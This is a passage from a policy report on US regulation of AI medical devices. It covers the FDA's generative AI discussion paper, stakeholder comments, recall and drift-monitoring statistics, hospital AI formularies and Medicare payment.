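The agency also suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A chatbot that gives people with chest pain the same advice as a typical doctor might pass such a test. This comparison is sensible where the value of the advice is already well established. It would not show whether patients follow a chatbot's advice as readily as a doctor's, or whether the product improves on current care.

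Two of the 26 questions come close to addressing the study's concern. The FDA asks about the choice of confirmation method in Question 11 and about sample sizes in Question 12. It concedes that some of these designs may not include enough patients to test traditional measures of effectiveness. The sample-size calculations in the previous section suggest how large that shortfall could be.

#### Less evidence before sale

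In Question 18, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterward. For someone who accepts the study's conclusions, this is the most important question in the paper, because such a change could leave patients and doctors with less evidence when a device first goes on sale.

Lenz notes that the FDA already allowed for such a trade in its guidance on De Novo requests and premarket approval, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that if the FDA makes the trade for generative AI, it might extend the approach to other types of device. Such an extension is the most plausible way for the paper to affect products like those in the study.

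Lenz also thinks the ideas about evidence before sale fit within existing processes, while the ideas about monitoring may need new powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treats the need for legislation as an open question. If she is right, the FDA could require less evidence before sale under current law but might need Congress to act before it could fully enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

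### What industry told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and companies.

#### The Chamber of Commerce's letter

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed its letter on 19 October, the last day for comments. Its members include device makers, AI developers, health systems and employers who pay for health coverage. The Chamber supports the two-axis grid as a way to think about risk and accepts that risk should influence "the type and amount of evidence" a company supplies. It objects to other uses the FDA might make of the grid.

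The Chamber argues that a device's class, its possible predicates and its route to market depend on existing law, and that the grid should not become "a de facto new classification system". On that reading, a device with a suitable predicate could still use 510(k) even if the FDA rated it as risky. The FDA could ask for more evidence within that route, but only as much as the least burdensome rule allows.

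The Chamber also warns in its letter that if a small change in how a company describes its product brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products to fall just below the threshold instead of making them safer. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and clear criteria with worked examples so that two reviewers would rate the same product alike.

This is a good argument, and it applies even more strongly to the proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues. A compulsory trial for every class II device would impose the same requirement on an image-sharpening tool as on a sepsis alert. It would also make it much more expensive for developers to bring unregulated software under regulation.

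On testing, the Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies that software has general, humanlike ability. It would rather companies test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when a case needs escalation. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence.

One advantage of task-by-task testing, which the Chamber does not develop, is that a company that names a task precisely can also name the outcome it should affect. If the task is to recognize patients who need urgent care, researchers can measure how soon those patients get treatment and how many die. However, the Chamber's letter emphasizes performance, reliability and safety, and shadow deployment cannot provide outcome data.

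The Chamber does not consider software for patients automatically riskier than software for doctors. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but the FDA has reason to worry about software for patients, who are less able than doctors to recognize a wrong answer.

These points reflect a concern about investment. The Chamber writes that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools, discourage investors and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. In its letter, the Chamber focuses more on the danger of requiring too much. Requiring too little can also hurt sales, because hospitals that cannot tell good products from bad ones may hesitate to buy either.

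#### AdvaMed's case for existing powers

AdvaMed, the largest US lobbying group for device makers, argued after a November 2024 FDA advisory meeting on generative AI that the agency's existing powers, both before and after a device is sold, were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Device companies made a similar case in the consultation on real-world performance that closed in December 2025, as MedTech Dive reports. AdvaMed also wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI devices.

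AdvaMed and another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, also commented on the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance about applications for AI devices. They urged the agency to make the draft consistent with its other guidance on AI, according to RAPS. Companies have a legitimate interest in this, since conflicting documents can make it hard to know what a reviewer will accept.

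AdvaMed is largely right that the FDA can ask for clinical data in individual cases. But the August finding shows that the present system rarely leads to public outcome trials, and the least burdensome rule helps explain why. The claim that existing powers are sufficient is strong when applied to keeping inaccurate devices off the market, but weak when applied to learning which accurate devices help patients.

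#### The argument from changing software

Innolitics makes the fullest case for collecting evidence after a device goes on sale instead of before. It argues that a study before clearance measures one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the company has to pay for it before earning anything, which could bankrupt some companies. Monitoring after sale can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues for as long as hospitals use the product. Innolitics concludes that the change would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. The firm sells testing and regulatory services to device makers, so it has a financial interest in what the FDA requires.

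Transpara's updates since the MASAI trial support the industry's point about versions, although comparing versions on stored data can often deal with that problem. Monitoring needs a comparison group to show whether a tool changes patient outcomes, which is what an outcome trial tests. If 4% of patients die at hospitals that use a tool, that number alone doesn't show how many would have died without it. The FDA's suggested checks of benchmark scores, sampled outputs and performance drift would mostly measure whether a product still works as it did at launch.

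In April 2026, the FDA refused a radiology petition to exempt some AI devices from needing a new application for each update or new use. Of the 20 submissions on the petition, eight gave conditional support, the largest group (Innolitics, 2026). Most respondents wanted safeguards such as monitoring and performance benchmarks in return for the exemption. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition as written, partly because they thought the systems for monitoring devices were inadequate.

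#### Companies that want clearer rules

Some companies would welcome more detailed requirements. The Consumer Technology Association complained in a letter to the FDA that no standard guidelines exist for proving that generative AI tools are accurate and clinically valid. It said this makes it harder for hospitals to adopt the tools and for insurers to cover them.

Individual manufacturers expressed milder views to MedTech Dive. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc praised the discussion paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies could face a patchwork of rules.

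Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the same outlet that most companies with generative AI tools are staying in areas that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. This supports one of industry's better arguments, that if the FDA asks for much more evidence, some companies may redesign or relabel their products to avoid review, leaving patients with less protection than they have now. The risk is greatest for software near the legal boundary and lower for products like bleed detectors, which companies have little chance of presenting as administrative tools.

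### What doctors and patients asked for

Medical societies raised concerns about patient outcomes long before the August study. After the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the American Medical Association responded with a letter to the acting commissioner. The letter asked the agency to make a focus on patient outcomes a "foundational requirement" of development, according to Robeznieks in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*.

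In 2026 the AMA called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. This wording is close to the FDA's, and by itself it leaves open whether a high-risk product should need an outcome trial.

Radiologists have been more critical of the present system. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, told the FDA in comments for the 2024 advisory meeting that it supports AI that is "safe, effective, and clinically useful". Al-Faruque reports that the college wanted the agency to update its routes to market for generative AI, while AdvaMed thought the existing ones were sufficient. The college's members read scans alongside these products every day, so they have more direct experience of them than most of the groups that commented. They also have a professional interest in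 how much of their work software takes over.

Provider groups that commented in October 2026 want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is convincing for accuracy tests, because the developer has the model and the test data. It is less convincing for outcomes, which depend on how hospital staff use the output, so a developer cannot run a good outcome trial without hospitals willing to take part.

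Patient advocates have focused on products already in use, and their requests would not lead to trials before clearance. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. In the 2025 consultation, patients asked for stronger reporting of problems after sale.

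### The next steps in Washington

HHS told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper will inform future guidance but gave no date. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. It compares the process with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, when the agency published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its key guidance years later.

The agency's stated aims make a general outcome requirement unlikely. In its August press release, the FDA linked the paper to a Trump administration priority of bringing innovative medical products to market faster. Eglovitch quotes the paper's goal of a "nimble regulatory approach that employs least burdensome principles". Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not changed how it regulates AI that counts as a medical device, despite the administration's push for deregulation.

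It is unclear whether the device center's priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, include guidance on generative AI. The center's fiscal 2026 list included guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. That topic is narrow, but any benefit from these devices is one patients would feel, such as less depression, so the guidance would be a natural place for the FDA to explain when it expects patient-centered endpoints. For the much larger group of devices in the August study, guidance on applications for AI devices in general would matter more than guidance limited to chatbots.

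The law that lets the FDA collect fees from device makers expires at the end of September 2027, and Congress often changes device rules when it renews this law. It created the trial registration duty in the 2007 renewal and narrowed the least burdensome rule in the 2012 one. The 2027 renewal is therefore the most likely opportunity to make pre-registration compulsory or to give the FDA clearer power to ask for outcome evidence.

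## Monitoring devices after clearance

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies mainly on companies and hospitals to report problems. Hospital staff can usually tell when an infusion pump has failed, but they may never learn that software missed a small bleed on a scan, because the radiologist either finds the bleed anyway or misses it too.

### How the FDA learns of problems now

Manufacturers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

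Under the reporting rules, a device malfunctions if it does not meet its specifications or perform as intended. This definition works poorly for software that makes some mistakes even when working normally. Scaida BrainCT-ICH missed about 13% of bleeds in its maker's own test. If it misses one at a hospital, it is performing as specified, and staff have little reason to file a report. If its miss rate doubled, it would arguably have malfunctioned, but nobody could tell from a single scan.

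The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It suggested adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital serves. These fields would help someone who already suspects a problem, but a doctor who hasn't noticed a wrong output won't report it. A lack of reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, like the one cited for mlHealth 360's predicate, is therefore weak evidence that a device is accurate.

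Recalls are similarly limited because someone has to identify a defect first. If software performs poorly at one hospital because of an unusual scanner, the maker may not hear about it or may not consider it a fault in the product. A company that does correct or remove a device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA, which lists recalls in a public database.

Since December 2022, US law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make to the device, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a bleed detector might get permission to retrain its software on more scans, as long as each new version does at least as well on a fixed set of test scans. Adding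 detection of a different disease would normally fall outside the plan.

These plans can stop a bad update before it reaches patients. But a new version can pass every test and still fail on patients the test scans don't represent. The tests also happen only when the maker changes something. Lenz notes the same limit in the FDA's quality rules, where a design change triggers new checks after release, but performance can drift even when the design hasn't changed.

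The FDA can also order a company to study a device already on sale, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This power covers certain class II and III devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. In September 2025, eleven months before the study by Abulibdeh and colleagues, the Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank, proposed closer inspection of AI devices when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. Targeting inspections this way would save money, but the FDA would still need a way to identify those devices.

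### What the recall study found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on recalls of AI devices. It was published about a year before the August 2026 study. In November 2024, the researchers matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those listed.

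Each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event, so a single problem could count as several. The 60 devices averaged three events each. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. Software that only reads scans could hardly cause these, so some of the recalls probably had nothing to do with AI.

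Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This share may partly reflect how new the devices were, since a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year. Allowing for different lengths of follow-up, the team estimated that 96.6% of devices remained free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore highest in the first year, though still only about 3.4%.

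The team also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean about 10% of the others were.

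An association like this can help a buyer predict which devices are more likely to be recalled, but it does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. A CT scanner with one AI feature has many more parts that can fail than a standalone program, and its maker may be less likely to report a clinical test of that feature. Lee and colleagues do not list hardware versus software among the factors they adjusted for. They also relied on public summaries, so some of the "unvalidated" devices may have had tests that were not made public.

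The result for publicly traded companies is also hard to interpret. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. (The American Hospital Association mistakenly gave 53% as their share of recalls.) Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to rushed launches. But recalls also depend on how hard a company looks for problems, and large companies may sell more devices, hear from more users and have more staff to investigate complaints.

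The study offers limited support for outcome trials because its definition of validation could include an accuracy test on stored scans. Among devices with at least one recall, those with retrospective validation averaged 1.9 events and those with prospective validation 2.0, compared with 3.4 for those with neither. Prospective testing did no better than retrospective testing by this measure, though the averages leave out devices that had no recalls.

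### How long it takes to notice drift

Performance drift is a change in a device's accuracy over time. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients, even if the software stays the same. Drift was a central concern of the FDA's September 2025 request for comments. According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted that makers mostly evaluate AI devices with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions.

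Suppose a bleed detector finds 90% of bleeds when a hospital installs it but later finds only 85%. With 50 confirmed bleeds a month, it will miss seven or eight a month instead of five. One such month is weak evidence of a decline, because a detector that still had 90% sensitivity would miss eight or more in about one month out of eight.

Statisticians can estimate how many confirmed cases the hospital needs with this formula:

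n = [1.96 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)²

p0 is the old sensitivity and p1 is the new one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the earlier trial calculations. For a drop from 90% to 85%, the part in square brackets is 0.588 + 0.300 = 0.888. Its square is 0.788, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 315 cases. At 50 cases a month, the hospital needs a little over six months to collect them.

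The table shows how the wait depends on how far sensitivity falls. The last column assumes that 20 hospitals of the same size pool their data and that sensitivity falls at all of them.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital, 50 cases a month | 20 hospitals, 1,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 7 weeks | 3 days |
| 85% | 315 | 6 months | 10 days |
| 87% | 840 | 17 months | 4 weeks |
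| 89% | 7,240 | 12 years | 7 months |

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes the hospital already knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to measure that sensitivity from its own patients, it needs about 680 cases before the change and 680 after, which would take more than two years in total. A small hospital with five bleeds a month would need over five years just to collect the 315 cases.

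Somebody also has to confirm which patients had a bleed. Counting alerts takes much less work but is far less informative. If the hospital does 500 head scans a month and the software wrongly flags 5% of the scans that show no bleed, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% reduces the number of alerts from about 68 to 65. Staff would notice if alerts dropped to 20 but would have no reason to investigate a drop of three.

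Frequent checking also creates false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 stable tools at the 5% level, about one will, by chance, appear to have changed. If it repeats the tests every month without adjusting for this, it will soon be investigating tools that work fine.

### Pooling data in registries

A registry that pools data from many hospitals can find a shared problem before it affects as many patients. If a device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, it misses about 16 extra bleeds in every 315 cases, which is roughly the number of cases needed to detect the fall. Twenty hospitals monitoring separately would together miss about 315 extra bleeds before each had enough data. If they pooled their results, they would miss only about 16 extra bleeds in total, though in practice the number would be higher because hospitals take time to confirm and submit cases.

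Pooling works best when the same problem affects every hospital, for example after a faulty software update. If only one of the 20 hospitals has a problem, the combined sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.75%, and detecting that would take more than 110,000 cases. A registry therefore has to compare hospitals as well as pool their results. It could also group hospitals by scanner model, which might reveal a problem that no hospital could find alone.

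The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs such a registry, Assess-AI. According to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* (2024), it collects the AI's results together with patient demographics, scan details and information from the radiologist's report. The ACR's slides for the FDA (2024) explain that a hospital can compare its figures with national benchmarks and with those of similar facilities, such as facilities in the same region or with the same trauma level. Axis Imaging News reports that the registry also tracks how stable each algorithm is and how often it agrees with radiologists' reports.

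Agreement with the radiologist is a practical measure, but it is not the same as accuracy. If the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry will record agreement. A radiologist who has come to trust the software may also agree with it more often, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Follow-up scans and later diagnoses would catch some of these errors.

In recommendations to the White House, the college argued for national registries that would serve both hospitals and vendors, according to Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency*. The college added that registries could ease privacy concerns, because current requirements for sharing data are unclear. It would benefit if the government endorsed registries like its own, but the numbers support its argument.

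AMIA, a US association for specialists in health informatics, also asked the FDA to support data sharing across institutions. It recommended that monitoring cover clinical outcomes and usability as well as accuracy. The data the ACR listed when it launched Assess-AI do not include what happened to patients after their scans, so a registry of this type would have to collect much more to meet that recommendation.

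### Who should do the monitoring

This dispute predates the August 2026 study. RAPS reported that panel members at the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable. Some members questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comments on measuring real-world performance, with a deadline of 1 December, according to Crowell & Moring (2025). MedTech Dive reports that the agency received more than 100. The deadline passed more than eight months before the study appeared, so the consultation comments described below are not responses to it.

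#### Patients

Patients asked for more open monitoring and for measures that reflect their own experience. Andrea Downing, who leads the patient rights nonprofit Light Collective, wrote that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress. She told the FDA that these burdens rarely appear in the usual reports.

This is the closest any group in the consultation came to asking for patient-centered outcomes. It would also detect some harms that MAUDE cannot. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary scan and a week of poor sleep probably isn't a serious injury under the reporting rules, so nobody has to report it.

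Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist who has a chronic illness, asked that patients be told when AI contributes to decisions about their care and when a company updates a model. Patients who know this could report problems that doctors overlook. But they can rarely tell when software has misread a scan, so their reports can only supplement systematic checks.

#### Hospitals and doctors

Hospitals agreed that monitoring is necessary but wanted vendors to be responsible for it. In its letter of 1 December 2025, the AHA gave two main reasons. Hospitals often cannot see how a model reaches its results, which makes flaws harder to find. Rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff for continuous monitoring, which has kept many of them from adopting AI tools.

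The association proposed monitoring requirements that increase with risk, from periodic retesting to constant surveillance. Vendors would have to follow standards for what to measure, when to investigate, and what to tell users. In return, the association suggested, companies with detailed monitoring plans could cover more uses of a product in fewer 510(k) applications. The American College of Surgeons also supported having vendors, rather than surgeons, monitor the devices.

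The AHA also asked the FDA not to apply the standards to decision-support tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device. This would limit the burden on hospitals that build tools for their own use. It could also exempt products like Epic's sepsis model.

The American College of Radiology accepted a larger role for radiologists. In comments filed the same day as the hospitals' letter, it stressed continuous monitoring and testing at each site before use.

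#### Manufacturers

Device makers argued that existing rules are sufficient. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties that already apply to every device: collecting feedback, handling complaints, dealing with products that don't meet requirements, and making improvements, including through surveillance after sale. Olympus added that manufacturers already examine device logs and complaints.

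AdvaMed warned that duplicate or overly specific requirements could harm safety and innovation, and said no single approach to monitoring suits every device. That is reasonable, because devices fail in different ways and a company gains nothing from reporting the same problem twice.

The manufacturers' association went further, suggesting that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after sale. This argument is weak because a locked model cannot adapt when a hospital changes its scanner or its mix of patients, so its accuracy can fall.

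The existing duties also depend heavily on complaints, so they can miss errors that users don't notice. RAPS adds that complaint handling and feedback are among the problems FDA inspectors have cited most often under the quality rules that took effect in 2026. That finding covers all kinds of devices, but it makes these controls look weaker than the industry suggested.

#### Comments after the study

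The same disagreement continued in the October 2026 comments on generative AI, two months after the study. Vaidya reported on 22 October that provider groups again wanted developers to be responsible. The hospital association filed its recommendations on 19 October (AHA, 2026). On the industry side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for controls after sale proportionate to a device's risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

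The American Medical Association took a slightly different position in an issue brief reported on 2 November, which gave physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This seems more workable than making one party responsible for everything.

A vendor can compare results from all its customers, and only the vendor can fix the software. But it does not know which patients had a bleed unless hospitals tell it. A hospital has the diagnoses but usually too few cases to detect drift quickly. A sensible division of the work would make vendors responsible for analyzing the data, warning users and correcting faults, while hospitals supply confirmed results. Small hospitals would need help supplying them. An independent registry could do the analysis for both sides, so that vendors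 would not be the only ones evaluating their own products.

### Why monitoring seldom proves benefit

Monitoring can reveal a failure in a device's accuracy because hospitals' results can be compared with the maker's. If the maker reported a sensitivity of 90% and hospitals now measure 80%, the device has a problem. Death rates, however, can't be interpreted this way without a comparison group.

Adding patient outcomes to a registry would not fully establish whether a device helps patients. Suppose 20% of patients with brain bleeds die at hospitals that use an AI detector and 22% die at hospitals that don't. The detector may have saved lives, but hospitals that buy AI may also have more neurosurgeons or less severely ill patients. Researchers can adjust for differences that hospitals record, but they can't reliably adjust for unrecorded ones.

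Monitoring can make a helpful device appear to be failing. For example, a sepsis tool might flag 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the 60 cases. In the hospital's records, only 40 of the 100 alerts were followed by sepsis, so the tool seems to have become less accurate. If the maker retrained it on those records, the new version might stop flagging the patients whom early treatment helps.

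A comparison group would show the difference. If the hospital randomly withheld alerts in some wards, about 60 of every 100 similar patients there would develop sepsis, compared with 40 in wards where doctors saw the alerts. Registries could make such trials after clearance much cheaper, since they would already collect some of the data.

To give companies a reason to take part, Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the maker supplied confirmatory data. An ordinary 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, so this would probably require a change in the law. The policy's value would also depend heavily on what counted as confirmatory data. If another accuracy test were enough, a company could renew its clearance indefinitely without anyone finding out whether patients do better.

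## What hospitals, insurers and buyers abroad can ask for

Hospitals can decline to buy a device and insurers can decline to pay for it without waiting for the FDA or Congress to act. Two days after the study appeared, epocrates wrote that health systems hold "the realistic, near-term lever".

### How an AI formulary would work

Hospitals already control drugs in a similar way. A committee of doctors and pharmacists keeps a formulary, a list of the drugs the hospital uses, and reviews the evidence before adding a new one. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a formulary of AI tools, vet each tool against local standards and track its performance over time. They don't set out a procedure, but hospitals' practice with drugs suggests five steps:

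1. Request: A department names the tool, the patients it would cover and the result it should improve. The committee can later check a goal like "treat brain bleeds sooner", but not one like "modernize radiology".
2. Evidence review: The committee reads the FDA summary and any published trials, then questions the vendor.
3. Local test: Staff run the tool on the hospital's own recent cases, or in the background on new ones, without showing doctors the output.
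4. Limited use: One or two departments switch the tool on. The committee measures how often staff act on it and whether patients get treatment sooner.
5. Review or removal: On a date set in advance, the committee extends the tool's use, changes it or ends it. A major software update or a new scanner sends the tool back to step 3.

The local test can catch large failures but not small ones. If a hospital runs a bleed detector on 100 confirmed bleeds and the detector finds 87, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The hospital would notice a tool that found only a third of cases, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan, but it could easily fail to notice that the detector's true sensitivity was 82%.

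A hospital can first see effects on patients in step 4. A single hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a change in deaths, so it will mostly have to rely on measures such as time to treatment. A formulary is therefore more useful for keeping out inaccurate or unused tools than for proving that the others save lives.

Removing the tool may be the hardest step, because by then staff are used to it and the hospital may have signed a multi-year contract. The committee could ask for a right to cancel if the tool misses its agreed target.

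### Questions for the vendor

Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that practices should ask for the registration number and primary endpoint of a device's trial, and ask whether the trial's patients resembled their own and who was excluded. Ashoo tells doctors to ask for prospective data, patient-centered endpoints and validation in their own population.

The table combines the two lists and applies them to Scaida BrainCT-ICH, the bleed detector described in the first section. The answers come from its public FDA summary, and the last column lists what a buyer could ask next.

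| Question | Answer in the FDA summary | Follow-up for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a registered trial, and what was its primary endpoint? | The maker reported no clinical tests | Have you started a trial since clearance? |
| Did you test the software on new patients as they arrived? | No, on 294 existing scans | Which hospitals use it now, and can we see their results? |
| Did patients do better? | Not measured | How much sooner do radiologists open flagged scans? |
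| Were the patients like ours? | Scans came from three US institutions, and 64% showed a bleed | How well does it work on our scanners and on small bleeds? |
| Who was left out? | The software is only for patients aged 22 or over | Did you exclude poor-quality scans or patients with recent surgery? |

Scaida fails the first three questions, but that doesn't settle whether a hospital should buy it. A hospital can estimate the workload from the accuracy figures in the summary. With 500 head scans a month, 50 of them showing a bleed, the software would raise about 94 alerts, 43 of them correct and 51 false, and would miss about seven bleeds. Whether the software is worth about three alerts a day depends mainly on how long scans now wait for a radiologist.

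Other devices do better on the second question, such as Fifth Eye's Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability, which FDA authorized through its De Novo pathway. According to FDA's *CDRH Premarket Authorizations that Used Real-World Evidence*, the company ran a prospective validation study with data from consecutive patients in critical care and emergency units. Because the patients were consecutive, the company could not pick the easy cases. A buyer would still need to ask whether doctors who saw the output treated patients differently.

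Ashoo's examples of patient-centered endpoints include shorter hospital stays and faster treatment, which Abulibdeh and colleagues mostly class as process measures. A vendor could meet Ashoo's definition with a device that the study would not count among its three. His looser definition is probably more practical for purchasing decisions, because a hospital can measure length of stay and time to treatment itself.

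### Guidance, certification and local testing

The most prominent hospital guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025), predates the study by almost a year. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, wrote it with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. The guidance advises hospitals to put a formal group in charge of AI tools, from selection onwards. Before buying a tool, it says, hospitals should ask how the vendor tested it and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles their patients. It also advises hospitals to agree during contract negotiations on who will monitor the tool, and to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.

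This guidance covers much of what a formulary would, but neither organization set a minimum standard of accuracy or benefit. They say they do not intend it to validate the effectiveness of AI tools. It lists "use-case relevant outcomes" as one of the things to monitor.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work, and CHAI published detailed playbooks. The certification covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, not individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital can therefore still use devices that nobody has tested on patient outcomes. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

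Many hospitals that use predictive AI in their electronic health records report testing tools locally. This finding comes from a national survey of hospitals, analyzed by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

| Evaluation in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
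| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% |

Healthcare Dive reported lower figures from a *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data, in which 61% of hospitals using such models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. The difference probably comes mostly from how the studies counted. Chang and colleagues found similar figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, with 63% doing so for accuracy and 44% for bias.

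Both sets of figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded to the 2024 survey, usually through the chief information officer, and a hospital could answer yes after a very brief check. The survey also covers tools such as readmission scores and appointment scheduling, many of which are not FDA devices, so it gives little indication of how many hospitals test the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA's list.

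Small hospitals have the most trouble vetting AI. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (JAMA, 2026), Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may be unable to afford an independent bias audit. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no equivalent licensing agency.

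CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to fill this gap. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes the idea, and that critics fear an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. Hospitals could take the more modest step of sharing their formulary reviews. The evidence review in step 2 is the same everywhere, so one hospital could do it for many, and each hospital would then need only a short local test.

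Palmieri and colleagues expect judges to use the guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the software, while a small hospital could face a claim for failing to do something it couldn't afford. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability rules to make clear that using poorly validated tools carries legal risk. That would encourage testing, but it could also lead small hospitals to avoid useful tools.

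### How Medicare pays for AI software

Abulibdeh and colleagues want insurers and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to tie payment to demonstrated clinical benefit. They argue that insurers now cover FDA-cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes. That is only partly right for Medicare, the federal program CMS runs mainly for people aged 65 and over. The law limits Medicare to care that is "reasonable and necessary", and FDA authorization does not guarantee payment. How Medicare pays also depends on where the patient is treated.

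Medicare pays a fixed amount for a hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that uses a bleed detector usually gets no more than one that doesn't, so it pays for the software out of its own budget. A new technology can earn a temporary add-on payment, normally for two or three years, if its maker shows a "substantial clinical improvement". Viz.ai's stroke software was the first AI product to get one, for fiscal year 2021, and the payment was worth up to $1,040 per patient. CMS accepted that the software got patients treated sooner, which Abulibdeh and colleagues would probably count as a process measure. CMS has also let devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation skip the clinical improvement test.

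Hospital outpatient departments can bill separately for some AI analyses, such as estimates of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Doctors' offices can bill for a few others, including automated eye screening for people with diabetes. Office rates depend largely on the cost of staff time, equipment and supplies, which is an awkward way to price software sold per use. CMS asked for comments on this problem while setting its 2026 rates.

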